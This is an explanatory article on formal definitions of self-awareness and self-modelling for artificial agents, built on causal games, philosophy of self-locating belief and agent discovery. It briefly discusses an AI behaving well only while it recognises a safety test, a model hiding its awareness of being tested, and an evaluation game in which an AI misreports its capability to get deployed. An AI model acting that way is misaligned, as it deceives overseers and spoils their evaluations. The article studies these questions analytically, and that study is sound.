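# Formal definitions of self-modelling and self-awareness for artificial agents

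## Causal games and the terms used to describe agents in them

Formal definitions of self-modelling and self-awareness for artificial agents are attempts to state mathematically what it means for a decision-making machine to know about itself. Such an agent might know that it is an agent, or that some decisions are its own and others are not. It might also know its policy, which is the rule that links what it observes to what it does. Researchers want such definitions for a practical reason as well as a philosophical one. An AI system that recognises a safety test could behave well only while the test lasts, and the ability to recognise tests is hard to measure without an exact definition.

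Most of the definitions use one of two kinds of model. In one, an agent predicts its own actions along with the rest of the world. The other is the causal game, a diagram of causes and effects in which some of the variables are agents' choices. Causal games have precise terms for what an agent decides, sees and wants, and the definitions of awareness rely heavily on these terms.

### Causal graphs and interventions

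A causal graph consists of variables and arrows between them. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. The parents of a variable V are the variables with arrows into V.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the economist Michael Spence's job-market example throughout. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, and this temperament influences whether the worker goes to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees the worker's education, but not the temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. The arrows between these three variables run from temperament to university and from university to the offer.

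To put numbers on a graph, a modeller gives each variable a probability distribution that depends on its parents. The probability of a complete outcome v is then a product with one factor for each variable:

Pr(v) = ∏ Pr(v | pa(V))

Here pa(V) stands for the values of V's parents. A graph with these probabilities is a Bayesian network, which is enough for making predictions from observations but not for working out the effects of changing a variable from outside. An intervention, written do(Y = y), sets the variable Y to the value y regardless of its parents' values. This removes the factor for Y from the formula and leaves every other factor unchanged. The network is causal if this procedure gives the right answer for every possible intervention.

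Suppose half of all workers are hard-working, half of the hard-working ones go to university, and no lazy worker does. Everyone who goes to university is then hard-working, so Pr(hard-working | university) = 1. But if a ministry picks a worker at random and sends them to university, the chance that this worker is hard-working is still one half, so Pr(hard-working | do(university)) = 1/2. The intervention cuts the arrow from temperament to university, so attendance is no longer evidence of temperament. A soft intervention replaces the rule that determines a variable without fixing its value, as a lottery for university places would.

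Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, associates predictions with "seeing", interventions with "doing", and counterfactual questions with "imagining". One counterfactual question is whether a lazy worker who stayed at home would have got the job if they had had a degree. Answering such questions requires a structural causal model, in which every variable is a deterministic function of its parents and its own background noise, so all the randomness comes from the noise. One updates the probabilities of the noise given what actually happened, applies the intervention, and recomputes everything downstream.

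### Adding agents to the graph

In 2003 Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended these networks to several decision-makers with the multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID. The arrows between non-decision variables in a MAID need not stand for causes, so Benthall and Lujan (2026) are a little generous in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* when they credit Koller and Milch with the first synthesis of causal modelling and game theory. Hammond and colleagues added the requirement that these arrows be causal and introduced the name "causal game".

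A causal game has three types of variables. Chance variables describe the environment. Agents choose the values of decision variables, which have no probability distribution until an agent supplies one. Utility variables are numbers that measure how well an agent has done, and each agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its own.

Arrows into a decision variable are information links, which show what the agent observes when it chooses. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same convention for diagrams with a single agent. In the job-market game, the firm's decision has an arrow from university but none from temperament, and this missing arrow is the only way the model represents the firm's ignorance of temperament.

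The fullest version of the object is the structural causal game. In the definition that Hammond and colleagues give, it is a pair M = (G, θ), where the graph is G = (N, E ∪ V, L) and the parts are as follows (the letter L for the arrows is a change from their notation):

- N = {1, …, n} is the set of agents.
- V is the set of ordinary variables, which divides into chance variables X, decision variables D and utility variables U. Each decision and each utility belongs to one agent, so agent i has decisions Dⁱ and utilities Uⁱ.
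- E is the set of noise variables, one for each member of V and all independent of one another.
- L is the set of arrows, which form no loops.
- θ gives the distribution of each noise variable and, for each chance and utility variable, the function that fixes it from its parents. It has no entry for the decisions.

The definition also requires that the result be a structural causal model whatever deterministic rules the agents put in the empty places. A plain causal game has only conditional probabilities in place of the equations, so it can be used to answer questions about interventions but not about counterfactuals. A MAID also drops the causal reading of the arrows.

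Researchers have used these models to study AI safety. Benthall and Lujan list work on systems that tamper with their own reward and on what it means for an AI system to be honest, deceptive or manipulative.

### Policies, best responses and equilibria

An agent fills the gap at a decision variable D with a decision rule π(d | pa(D)), which gives the probability of each action d for each thing the agent may observe. An agent's policy πⁱ is the collection of its decision rules, and a policy profile π = (π¹, …, πⁿ) contains one policy for every agent. Once a profile is in place, nothing in the game lacks a distribution. With the noise averaged out, the joint distribution is

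Pr(x, d, u; π) = ∏ Pr(v | pa(V)) × ∏ π(d | pa(D))

where the left-hand product runs over the chance and utility variables and the right-hand one over the decisions. The first group of factors belongs to the world and the second to the agents.

Each agent's expected utility is the average, under this distribution, of the sum of its utility variables. An agent's policy is a best response if no other policy would give the agent a higher expected utility, given the other agents' policies. A policy profile is a Nash equilibrium if every agent's policy is a best response to the others.

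With one agent, only the best response matters. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse in the middle of three squares, which chooses to go left or right over ice. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing right has an expected value of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left has an expected value of 0.3, so the best policy is to choose right.

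A game with several agents may have more than one equilibrium. In the job-market game, a worker gains 5 utility from a job, and going to university lowers utility by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. If workers are equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, Hammond and colleagues find three types of equilibrium. In the first, no worker goes to university (the worker's expected utility is 5). In the second, every worker goes (3.5). In the third, hard workers go half the time and lazy workers never go (4). A question such as "how well off is the worker?" therefore has an answer for each equilibrium, unless the modeller has some reason to pick among them.

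Information links also represent memory. An agent has perfect recall if each of its decisions has information links from all its earlier decisions and from everything it observed when it made them. A causal game can therefore represent an agent's knowledge of what it did before, which is a modest piece of self-knowledge. Koller and Milch proved that sufficient recall, a somewhat weaker condition than perfect recall, guarantees at least one Nash equilibrium.

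### Mechanism variables

The graph of the mouse's problem shows that the choice affects the position and the position affects the reward, but not why the mouse goes right. To represent that, Hammond and colleagues add a mechanism variable for every variable in the graph, which stands for the rule by which the original variable gets its value. For a chance or utility variable, the mechanism is its conditional distribution, and for a decision variable, it is the agent's decision rule.

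The mouse's diagram then has two rows. The bottom row is the original chain, from choice to position to reward. The top row contains the mechanism for each of these variables: the mouse's policy above the choice, the slipperiness of the ice above the position, and the location of the cheese above the reward. Each mechanism has an arrow down to the variable it governs. Two more arrows run along the top row to the policy, one from the slipperiness and one from the cheese's location, because the mouse would adopt a different policy if either changed enough. Kenton and colleagues look for arrows like these two in experimental data to find out which parts of a system are agents.

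An assumption about how the agent chooses makes its policy depend on the other mechanisms. Hammond and colleagues write this assumption as a rationality relation, which lists the decision rules the agent might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. The usual assumption is that agents play best responses, but the relation can also describe an agent that settles for a good enough decision rule.

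Mechanism variables, unlike ordinary causal models, can distinguish changes an agent learns of before settling on its policy from changes it doesn't. Hammond and colleagues call the first kind pre-policy interventions and the second kind post-policy interventions. Suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. If the mouse has already settled on its policy and doesn't know of the change, it goes right and gets 0.3 on average. If it learns of the change before settling, perhaps over many repeated trials, it goes left and gets 0.7. In the diagram, a pre-policy intervention acts on the top row, so its effect can spread to the policy, while a post-policy intervention acts only on the bottom row.

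The gap between the two can be larger when agents respond to one another. In the job-market game, the worker's best policy depends on the firm's policy and vice versa, so arrows run both ways between the two policies, and the top row, unlike the bottom one, may contain loops. If a lottery sends half the workers to university regardless of temperament, and the firm knows this, the firm learns nothing about temperament from a degree. Its best policy is then to hire everyone, and the worker's expected utility is 5 minus an average cost of 0.75, or 4.25. If instead someone forces a worker to attend and the firm does not find out, the worker's expected utility may be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, depending on the equilibrium the firm was playing.

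Hammond and colleagues treat an intervention as visible either to all agents or to none. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) removes that restriction, so each agent may know of some interventions and not others. An agent is aware of an intervention, in this narrow sense, if it can take the intervention into account when it picks a policy.

### The evaluation game

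*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes a small game between an AI system and a human. The game combines all of these elements and can be used to try out the definitions of belief and awareness. The AI system, A, has a capability level C, which is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. A observes C and reports either "high" or "low" (decision Dᴬ). The human, H, sees both C and the report, then decides whether to deploy the system (decision Dᴴ). The game therefore has information links from C to Dᴬ, from C to Dᴴ and from Dᴬ to Dᴴ. A report is honest if it matches C.

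| Report | Human's decision | Utility to the AI | Utility to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Deploy | 1 | 1 |
| Honest | Do not deploy | −1 | 0 |
| Dishonest | Deploy | 1 | −5 |
| Dishonest | Do not deploy | −1 | 0 |

The AI's utility depends only on whether it is deployed, not on honesty itself. Foxabbott and colleagues state that it is a Nash equilibrium for the AI always to report honestly and for the human to deploy it if and only if the report is honest.

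If the AI lies with probability h when its capability is high and with probability l when it is low, its expected utility is 1 − 2(0.1h + 0.9l), because it is not deployed when it lies. This reaches its maximum of 1 when h and l are both zero. An AI that always reports low capability would get 0.8. If the AI is honest, the human gets 1 for deploying it and 0 for refusing in either state, so always deploying is optimal and yields 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so these policies form an equilibrium, in which each side's expected utility is 1.

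In another equilibrium, the AI always lies and the human never deploys. The AI gets −1 whatever it reports, and the human would lose 5 by deploying a liar, so again neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. But this equilibrium depends on the human refusing to deploy even after an honest report, which would be a mistake. Requiring the human to choose well after every possible report, including those the AI never makes, removes this equilibrium and leaves the honest one.

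The game becomes a structural causal game when the randomness in C comes from an explicit source, such as a ten-sided die, with capability high if the die lands on ten and low otherwise. Suppose the die lands on ten, the AI reports "high" and the human deploys it. To work out what would have happened if the AI had reported "low", we keep the die at ten and the human's policy unchanged. The human would then see a mismatch and refuse to deploy the AI, and the AI would get −1.

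### The assumption of common knowledge

In that equilibrium, honesty benefits the AI because the human can see C. To reason this way, the AI must know that the human can see C, what the human wants, and that the human knows what the AI wants. Foxabbott and colleagues point out that in any MAID, all agents are assumed to hold correct beliefs about the world, about one another's beliefs, about beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. They built the example to show what goes wrong when the AI mistakes the honesty test for a test of its capabilities. Hammond and colleagues make the same assumption for causal games when they take the values of the parameters to be "known by all agents", and they note that relaxing it introduces complications they do not address.

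Game theorists have long been able to model players who are unsure of, say, each other's payoffs. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) points out that the standard techniques, which go back to John Harsanyi, still require every player to be aware of all the possible moves. A companion paper, *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007), separates the modeller's game, which describes reality, from the games that describe each player's view of the situation. An ordinary causal game uses a single graph for both.

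That single graph must also represent what the agent knows about itself. The decision Dᴬ belongs to the AI because the modeller labelled it so. An information link can give the AI the value of C, which is a fact about the AI, but nothing in the graph represents the AI's knowing that this fact is about itself or that Dᴬ is its own choice. Two AI systems could have the same observations and utilities, while one takes the report to be its own decision and the other takes it to be the output of some process elsewhere. The structural causal game (G, θ) would be identical for both. A modeller who solves the game will assume that each system picks the best policy for Dᴬ, and so will have presupposed self-awareness without defining it.

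## Choosing which kind of self-awareness to define

An AI system that observes its own capability level, as in the evaluation game, may count as self-aware under one definition but not another. "Self-awareness" covers several capacities, and an agent can have some without the others. A formula that fits one capacity may leave out the rest, so anyone writing a definition has to pick a capacity first.

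### Four capacities

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) divides self-awareness into knowledge of facts about oneself, self-location, introspection and self-reflection. Ward argues that self-awareness is one of three necessary conditions for an AI system to count as a person, along with agency and theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others.

Knowledge of facts about oneself is much like other knowledge. A person can learn about their own lungs from an anatomy textbook, and a language model can learn the details of its architecture if they appear in its training text. With this kind of knowledge, a model can give the date its training data ends instead of guessing or giving another model's date.

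Self-location is knowing that certain facts apply to oneself and acting accordingly. Ward's example is an AI system that knows systems of a certain type should send their users regular updates. It sends them if it also knows that it is a system of that type, but otherwise it may be able to state the rule and still send nothing.

Introspection is learning about oneself from one's own internal states, in a way that isn't available to outside observers. For example, people can usually tell that they want lunch without watching their own behaviour. One test for a language model is to ask it how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) are in part of its input, since its training text is unlikely to contain the answer. A model that knows its habits only from reading a review of itself knows facts about itself but hasn't introspected.

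Self-reflection is assessing one's own decisions, beliefs or goals and changing them as a result. Ward connects it with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of desires about desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. The mouse on the ice does not self-reflect. It will go left instead of right if it learns that someone has moved the cheese, but it never considers whether to keep wanting cheese.

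Self-reflection is also the hardest of the four to fit into a causal game, where each agent maximizes utilities that the modeller fixed in advance. Ward notes that self-reflection seems to go beyond the standard picture of a rational agent. In 2025 he knew of no test for it in AI systems, and he left open whether a system could change its goals just by reasoning within a conversation or would need to keep learning afterwards.

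### The shopper and the trail of sugar

People can know a fact about themselves without knowing that it is about them, but this is rare, so the distinction is easy to overlook. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, and eventually Perry realised that he was that shopper.

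Sider, in *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, asks what change in the shopper's beliefs made him stop following the trail. He already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and this belief was true and about him. But he lacked the belief that he would express as "I am making a mess". Believing that "John Perry is making a mess" would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry. The same problem arises for any description that doesn't use "I" or an equivalent.

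The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* distinguishes self-locating beliefs, which concern the believer's own place in the world, from beliefs about what the world is like. *On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) retells Hector-Neri Castañeda's case of a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then suffers an injury that causes amnesia. The soldier could later read every history of the battle and know more about its hero than anyone else alive, without knowing that he is the hero.

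Some philosophers doubt that words like "I" are essential in the way this argument suggests. More than forty years later, Perry (2022) was still defending the claim, at least in his own sense of the term, in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* A designer of artificial agents needs only the weaker claim that two agents with the same information about the world may act differently if only one of them knows which agent it is.

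A variation on the evaluation game illustrates this. Two AI systems, A and B, take identical tests, and each reports its own capability as "high" or "low". A's capability is high and B's is low. Both have read a file that says so, but neither can observe its own capability directly. The human deploys a system only if its report is honest, and each system gets 1 if it is deployed and −1 otherwise. A system that thinks it is equally likely to be A or B expects 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0 from either report. If it learns that it is A, it will report "high" and get 1, even though its beliefs about A's capability, B's capability and the rules of the test have not changed.

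The two best-known models of these beliefs come from Perry and David Lewis. Perry keeps the ordinary account of what a person believes and explains the difference by how they believe it. Lewis changes the account of what they believe by adding a position to each possible world. This gives a centred world, which is a pair (w, a) where w is a complete account of how things are and a is an individual in w. The undecided AI system considers both (w, A) and (w, B) possible. Because w is the same in both pairs, the system could not work out whether it is A or B from facts about w alone. Learning that it is A rules out (w, B).

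A modeller could imitate this in a causal game by adding a chance variable that takes the value A or B and an information link from that variable to the system's decision. This gives the right payoffs but, as with the capability level, does not represent that the system knows the value is about itself.

### Awareness of an agent and awareness of oneself

Philosophers call awareness of an agent under a description *de dicto*, awareness of a particular agent *de re*, and awareness of oneself as oneself *de se*. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (Naumov and Pavlova, 2025) gives exact conditions for *de dicto* and *de re* awareness, and for an agent's knowledge of its own properties.

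Their models contain a set of possible worlds and a set of agents, and not every agent has to be present in every world. For each agent a, the model also specifies which worlds a cannot tell apart. A formula φ stands for a property of an agent, such as being a police car, and "w, a ⊩ φ" means that agent a has the property φ in world w. The three conditions, slightly reworded, are:

- w, a ⊩ Dφ (*de dicto* awareness) if every world that a cannot tell apart from w contains at least one agent with the property φ.
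- w, a ⊩ Rφ (*de re* awareness) if some agent b has the property φ in w, and b is present in every world that a cannot tell apart from w.
- w, a ⊩ Kφ ("knows φ about herself") if a has the property φ in every world that a cannot tell apart from w.

Naumov and Pavlova illustrate these with Ann, who is leaving a museum. She sees an unmarked police car parked in front of the entrance but doesn't know it is a police car. She gets a text that her self-driving taxi has arrived, but the taxi is around the corner, out of sight. As far as she can tell, she could be in either of two worlds. In w₁, the actual world, the car in front of her is a police car and the taxi is a different car. In w₂, the car in front of her is the taxi and there is no second car.

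Ann is aware of a taxi *de dicto*, because there is a taxi near the museum in both worlds. But she isn't aware of it *de re*, because the car that is actually her taxi doesn't exist in w₂. She is aware of the police car *de re*, because the car in front of her exists in both worlds and is in fact a police car, but not *de dicto*, because w₂ contains no police car.

The same conditions can describe the shopper. Let φ be the property of making a mess, and suppose the shopper can't tell the actual world, in which his own sack is torn, from one in which another shopper's sack is torn. Someone is making a mess in both worlds, so Dφ holds. He is the one actually making the mess, and he is present in both worlds, so Rφ holds too. But Kφ fails, because in the second world he isn't making a mess. When he looks into his cart, he can rule out the second world, and Kφ becomes true. So he was aware of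 the messy shopper both *de dicto* and *de re* before he knew that it was him.

Rφ is true even while he is still hunting for the culprit, because an agent is present in every world it considers possible, and the logic therefore treats every agent as aware of its own presence. Naumov and Pavlova make this an axiom, φ → Rφ, and call it "Self-Awareness". It means that an agent with any property is aware *de re* of someone with that property. The axiom follows from how they set up the models, so it can't be used to find out whether a given agent is self-aware.

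Castañeda's soldier is a harder case. Suppose he has read so much that only the actual world remains possible for him. He is the hero in that world, so the condition for Kφ holds and the logic implies that he knows he is the hero, but he doesn't. The logic fails because its indistinguishability relation holds between worlds, so an agent can be unsure which world it is in but not which agent it is. One repair is to let the relation hold between pairs of a world and an agent, as in Lewis's centred worlds. The soldier then can't tell the pair (w, the hero) from the pair (w, some other veteran), and Kφ is false until he can.

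### Other ways to divide the subject

Researchers who test language models often use the term "situational awareness" for a mixture of these capacities. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines it for a model M by three conditions. M must know in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like M, it must be able to recognise which of these stages it is in, and its knowledge of both must be self-locating. The paper explains the last condition with an imaginary Brad Pitt, who wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication for a serious illness. He won't look for the medication until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. In Ward's terms, the definition requires self-location and knowledge of facts about oneself, but not introspection or self-reflection.

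An appendix to the same paper turns the definition into formulas. M knows a proposition if it answers "Yes" to every wording of the question whether the proposition is true. The first condition is that M knows every proposition in some set of facts about how developers make models like M. The second is that, for any input from the training or test data, M knows that the input comes from training if and only if it does. The third stands in for self-location:

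knows_M(argmax_y R(y | x) = ŷ) ⇒ M(x) = ŷ

Here R(y | x) is M's reward for giving output y to input x. In words, if M knows that ŷ is the best output for it to give, then it gives ŷ, which corresponds to Brad Pitt taking his medication.

Berglund and colleagues claim only that their formalization shows that one is possible, not that it is particularly good. Its weak point is that it uses behaviour as the test of knowledge. A model trying to hide its knowledge of a test could answer "No" when asked whether it is being tested, and so fail the second condition, even though the definition is meant to catch such models. A model that understands its position but pursues a goal other than the reward would fail the third. The shopper's behaviour is limited as evidence in the same way, since his realisation made him stop only because he didn't want to make a mess. Any test of self-location through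 action depends on an assumption about what the agent wants. Causal games at least make that assumption explicit in their utility variables.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) instead divides self-awareness into five levels. At level 1 a system can identify itself as an AI, and at level 2 it can tell contexts such as evaluation and deployment apart. At level 3 it understands how it was trained, and at level 4 it reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future. At level 5, self-modelling, it predicts its own behaviour, models the limits of its reasoning, and works out what it would do in other circumstances. Each level is supposed to build on the one below through a type of reasoning. Induction (finding patterns) leads to level 2, abduction (finding the best explanation) to level 3, and deduction to level 4, while level 5 requires all three.

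The argument for this order is theoretical, and a simple program could be a counterexample. A chess program might correctly predict its own reply to any move by running a copy of itself, without representing the fact that it is a program. It would have part of level 5 but none of level 1. The levels therefore work better as a list of separate abilities than as a sequence in which each level requires the ones below it.

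*AI Awareness*, a review by Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), distinguishes metacognition (monitoring and regulating one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. They limit situational awareness to information that isn't tied to any particular agent or social group, which is almost the opposite of what Berglund and colleagues mean by the term. They rate self-driving cars high on situational awareness and give them none of the other three. A car that tracks traffic perfectly would not meet Berglund and colleagues' definition unless it also knew what kind of system it was and whether it was on a test track.

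These schemes also differ on self-modelling. Sahoo and colleagues use the phrase in two ways. "Abductive self-modelling", the step that leads to level 3, means forming hypotheses about what kind of system one is. For example, a model might infer from its lack of memory of earlier conversations that it is a certain type of neural network. At level 5, self-modelling mainly means predicting one's own behaviour. Li and colleagues' self-awareness category includes experiments in which language models predict their own answers, while their metacognition category includes experiments in which models describe habits they picked up in training. They concede that how far the two categories overlap depends on how one does the research. Ward counts both kinds of experiment as evidence of introspection. Berglund and colleagues' definition doesn't require a model to predict its own behaviour.

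Much of this disagreement is about whether a self-model describes what an agent is or predicts what it will do. A language model could know its own architecture in detail and still be very bad at predicting its answers, while the chess program can predict its own moves but knows little about how it is built. Formal models of agents that predict their own actions require a predictive self-model. For that purpose, a self-model is the part of an agent's model of the world that represents the agent itself and predicts what it will do.

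### Leaving consciousness out

None of these definitions covers phenomenal consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to have an experience. Most of these omissions are deliberate. Li and colleagues argue that nobody yet has a convincing test for it, and they point to evidence that people can take in information without being conscious of it, for instance in implicit learning. Ward discusses consciousness separately, in relation to how people should treat AI systems.

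In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) add practical reasons for defining awareness rather than consciousness. Theories of consciousness conflict, and AI may develop faster than the disputes can be settled. People also tend to treat consciousness as either present or absent, which is little help in comparing a swarm of firefighting drones with a program that reads medical images. Awareness comes in degrees and along several dimensions. They avoid even the philosopher Ned Block's "access consciousness", which concerns only whether information is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. They think it still implies a subject who has access to the information. On their account, a system can be aware without having a unified subject.

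That works for awareness of a fire, but not for self-location. In a swarm, the thought "I am A" might belong to a single drone, the whole swarm or the software that coordinates it, and whether the thought is true depends on which of these is thinking it. A definition of self-awareness therefore has to specify whose awareness it is about. Ward raises a similar problem for language models, since many copies of one model can run at once and it is unclear which of them, if any, would be the person.

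Critics argue that leaving out consciousness has drawbacks. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, distinguishes two ways of being involved in one's own experience. Pre-reflective awareness is the minimal sense in which an experience is mine, even when I am not thinking about myself. Reflective self-consciousness is the ability to make up one's own mind about what to think and do. Rousse directly criticises consciousness research that studies only experience, but purely functional definitions can miss both kinds of involvement.

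A definition of self-awareness that leaves out experience doesn't address whether a system could suffer, which on many views determines whether it has moral standing. Rousse cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's argument that suffering requires an experience that seems to be one's own. Most researchers who define self-awareness functionally would accept this limitation, since they don't claim to settle moral questions.

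The loss of reflective self-consciousness is more serious for them, because it concerns what self-knowledge is. If someone asks me whether I believe a food truck is closed, I look at the truck, not into my mind. My answer is a commitment, and I should withdraw it if the truck's window opens. Rousse thinks an agent with only accurate inner access would be merely an expert witness to its own beliefs. To answer for them, it must be able to form commitments under shared norms, keep them over time, notice when they conflict, revise them because they are wrong, and explain all this to others.

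A perfect score on an introspection test wouldn't show that an agent can do any of that. But most of Rousse's requirements concern what an agent does and why, so a formal model might capture them. For example, a language model that gives up a correct answer because a user objects has changed its output without learning of any mistake. To check for this, one could compare its responses to objections with and without evidence. Reflective self-consciousness, understood this way, is close to Ward's self-reflection. Pre-reflective awareness is different, because two systems could pass all the same tests and differ in whether they experience anything.

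### What a formal model has to contain

The table lists what a formal model needs to express each capacity and how much of that an ordinary causal game already provides.

| Capacity | What the model must contain | Ordinary causal game |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of facts about oneself | Variables for those facts, and information links from them to the agent's decisions | Provides this |
| *De dicto* awareness of an agent | Several possibilities, with some agent that fits the description in each | Only for properties that appear as variables |
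| *De re* awareness of an agent | A way to identify the same agent across possibilities | Takes it for granted, since everyone knows the set of agents |
| Self-location (*de se* awareness) | A marked position for "this agent", and possible uncertainty about who occupies it | Lacks this |
| Situational awareness, as Berglund and colleagues define it | Variables for stages such as testing and deployment, signs of the current stage, and self-location | Provides all but self-location |
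| Introspection | A variable for an internal state, with a link to the agent's decision but none to outside observers | Provides this, but not the agent's recognition of the state as its own |
| Self-modelling | A prediction of the agent's own actions within its model of the world | Lacks this |
| Self-reflection | Beliefs or goals that the agent can assess and change | Lacks this, since the modeller fixes the utilities |
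| Phenomenal consciousness | No agreed requirement | Lacks this |

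## Identifying the agent and the decisions that belong to it

To test whether a system knows which decisions are its own, a researcher needs a correct answer to compare with the system's. In the evaluation game, the modeller's labels provide that answer, but real systems have no such labels, so the researcher has to work out which variables are decisions and which agent each decision belongs to.

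Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently, which an experimenter can check. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an agent produces its outputs for reasons. For example, a firm chooses a price because it expects that price to maximize its profit, so it would choose another if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is also optimal, in a sense, for reducing the flow of water, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

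The rock is a problem for definitions that consider only what a system actually does. Laurent Orseau and colleagues, for example, count a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that the rock might pass this test. They add that the test can't work for a system with a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of its behaviour is already as short as it can be. Their own definition avoids both problems, but it requires experiments, or at least enough knowledge of the system to predict their results.

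### From experiments to decisions and utilities

The experimenter starts with a list of variables, each with its mechanism variable, and doesn't mark any of them as decisions or utilities. The experimenter must be able to measure and set every variable, including the mechanisms.

The first step is to find the graph's arrows. The experimenter picks two variables, W and V, and varies W while holding all the others fixed. If the distribution of V changes under at least one setting of the others, there is an arrow from W to V. Repeating this for every ordered pair gives the full graph, including any arrows between mechanisms.

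Next, the experimenter works out which arrows between mechanisms reflect something that an agent values for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues call these arrows terminal. Testing for them involves cutting variables off from their causes, by changing a variable's mechanism so that the variable ignores its parents. If M_V is the mechanism of V and M_W is the mechanism of W, an arrow from M_W to M_V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

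- M_V still responds to M_W when W no longer affects its children (the variables that W's arrows point to).
- M_V stops responding to M_W when V no longer affects its own children.

The first condition excludes things that matter only as a means to something else. The second excludes responses that have nothing to do with V's effects. For example, if a statute ties the pension formula to the wage formula, changing the wage formula also changes the pension formula. But this would happen even if pensions had no effect on anything, so nobody is adjusting pensions to achieve a result.

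The experimenter can then derive the game from the graph. For every terminal arrow from M_W to M_V, V is a decision and W is a utility. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. The remaining variables are chance variables.

### The mouse on the ice

In the mouse's problem, let p be the probability that the mouse moves the way it chose and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. The advantage of choosing right over choosing left is

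[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The mouse should therefore go right if p and q are both above one half or both below it, and left if one is above and the other below. Here is what an experimenter would see after telling the mouse about various changes:

| Experiment | p | q | Advantage of going right | Mouse's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Right |
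| Much slipperier ice | 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.4 | Left |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | −0.4 | Left |
| Slightly slipperier ice | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.16 | Right |

The second and third rows show that the policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, so the mechanism for each has an arrow to the policy. Forcing a different policy on the mouse changes neither the ice nor where the cheese tends to be, so there are no arrows in the other direction.

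To test whether the arrow from the ice is terminal, the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting its reward, say by giving it cheese 90% of the time wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care about the ice, so this arrow isn't terminal. The arrow from the cheese meets the first condition because the reward has no children. For the second condition, the experimenter sets p to 0.5, so that the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side whatever it chooses. Moving the cheese then gives it no reason to change its policy, so the arrow is terminal. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is its utility, and its position is a chance variable.

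As the last row of the table shows, an experimenter who tried only slightly slipperier ice would see no response and miss an arrow. Ties can also mislead the experimenter. When p is 0.5, both directions are equally good, so a mouse that switched between them arbitrarily might seem to be responding to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct game under five assumptions. Among other things, these require that agents play best responses in every situation and break ties in a fixed order, and that the experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule.

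The procedure also assumes that no two agents share a utility. In an assistance game, a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it can't observe directly, and both have the same utility. The procedure finds the right arrows but assigns all the decisions to one agent, because it groups decisions by the goal they serve, even when different parties make them with different information. The robot could still be right or wrong about which of the decisions are its own. Kenton and colleagues hope that a later version will be able to separate such agents.

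### Changes that the agent doesn't know about

All of these experiments assume that the mouse learns of each change before it settles on a policy. Kenton and colleagues make this concrete by repeating the game. A change to a mechanism applies to every trial, and the experimenter measures the policy after the mouse finishes learning. A change to one later trial comes too late for the mouse to adapt.

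Repetition also explains how a reward that follows a choice can have an arrow to the policy behind that choice. Suppose a program repeatedly picks a slot machine and receives a payout. The payout rule affects the payout in round one, which affects the program's policy in round two. If the modeller leaves round one out of the graph, the graph has a direct arrow from the payout rule to the policy. Hiding the payouts from the program would remove this arrow without changing the program's ability to learn.

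The mouse experiments all use what Hammond and colleagues call pre-policy interventions. To predict the effect of such an intervention, one changes the game and then solves it, whereas for a post-policy intervention one solves the original game and then makes the change. Hammond and colleagues stress that the two differ in what the agents know, not in the order of play.

Observation alone can't replace a pre-policy intervention. In the job-market game, no equilibrium has workers going to university by lottery, so someone who only watched the game at equilibrium would never see how a firm responds to a lottery.

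When agents know about different changes to a game, Mishra and colleagues put the changes in order and fix each agent's policy at the point where the game matches what that agent can see. The modeller then makes the remaining changes, one of which may reverse a change that an agent has already responded to.

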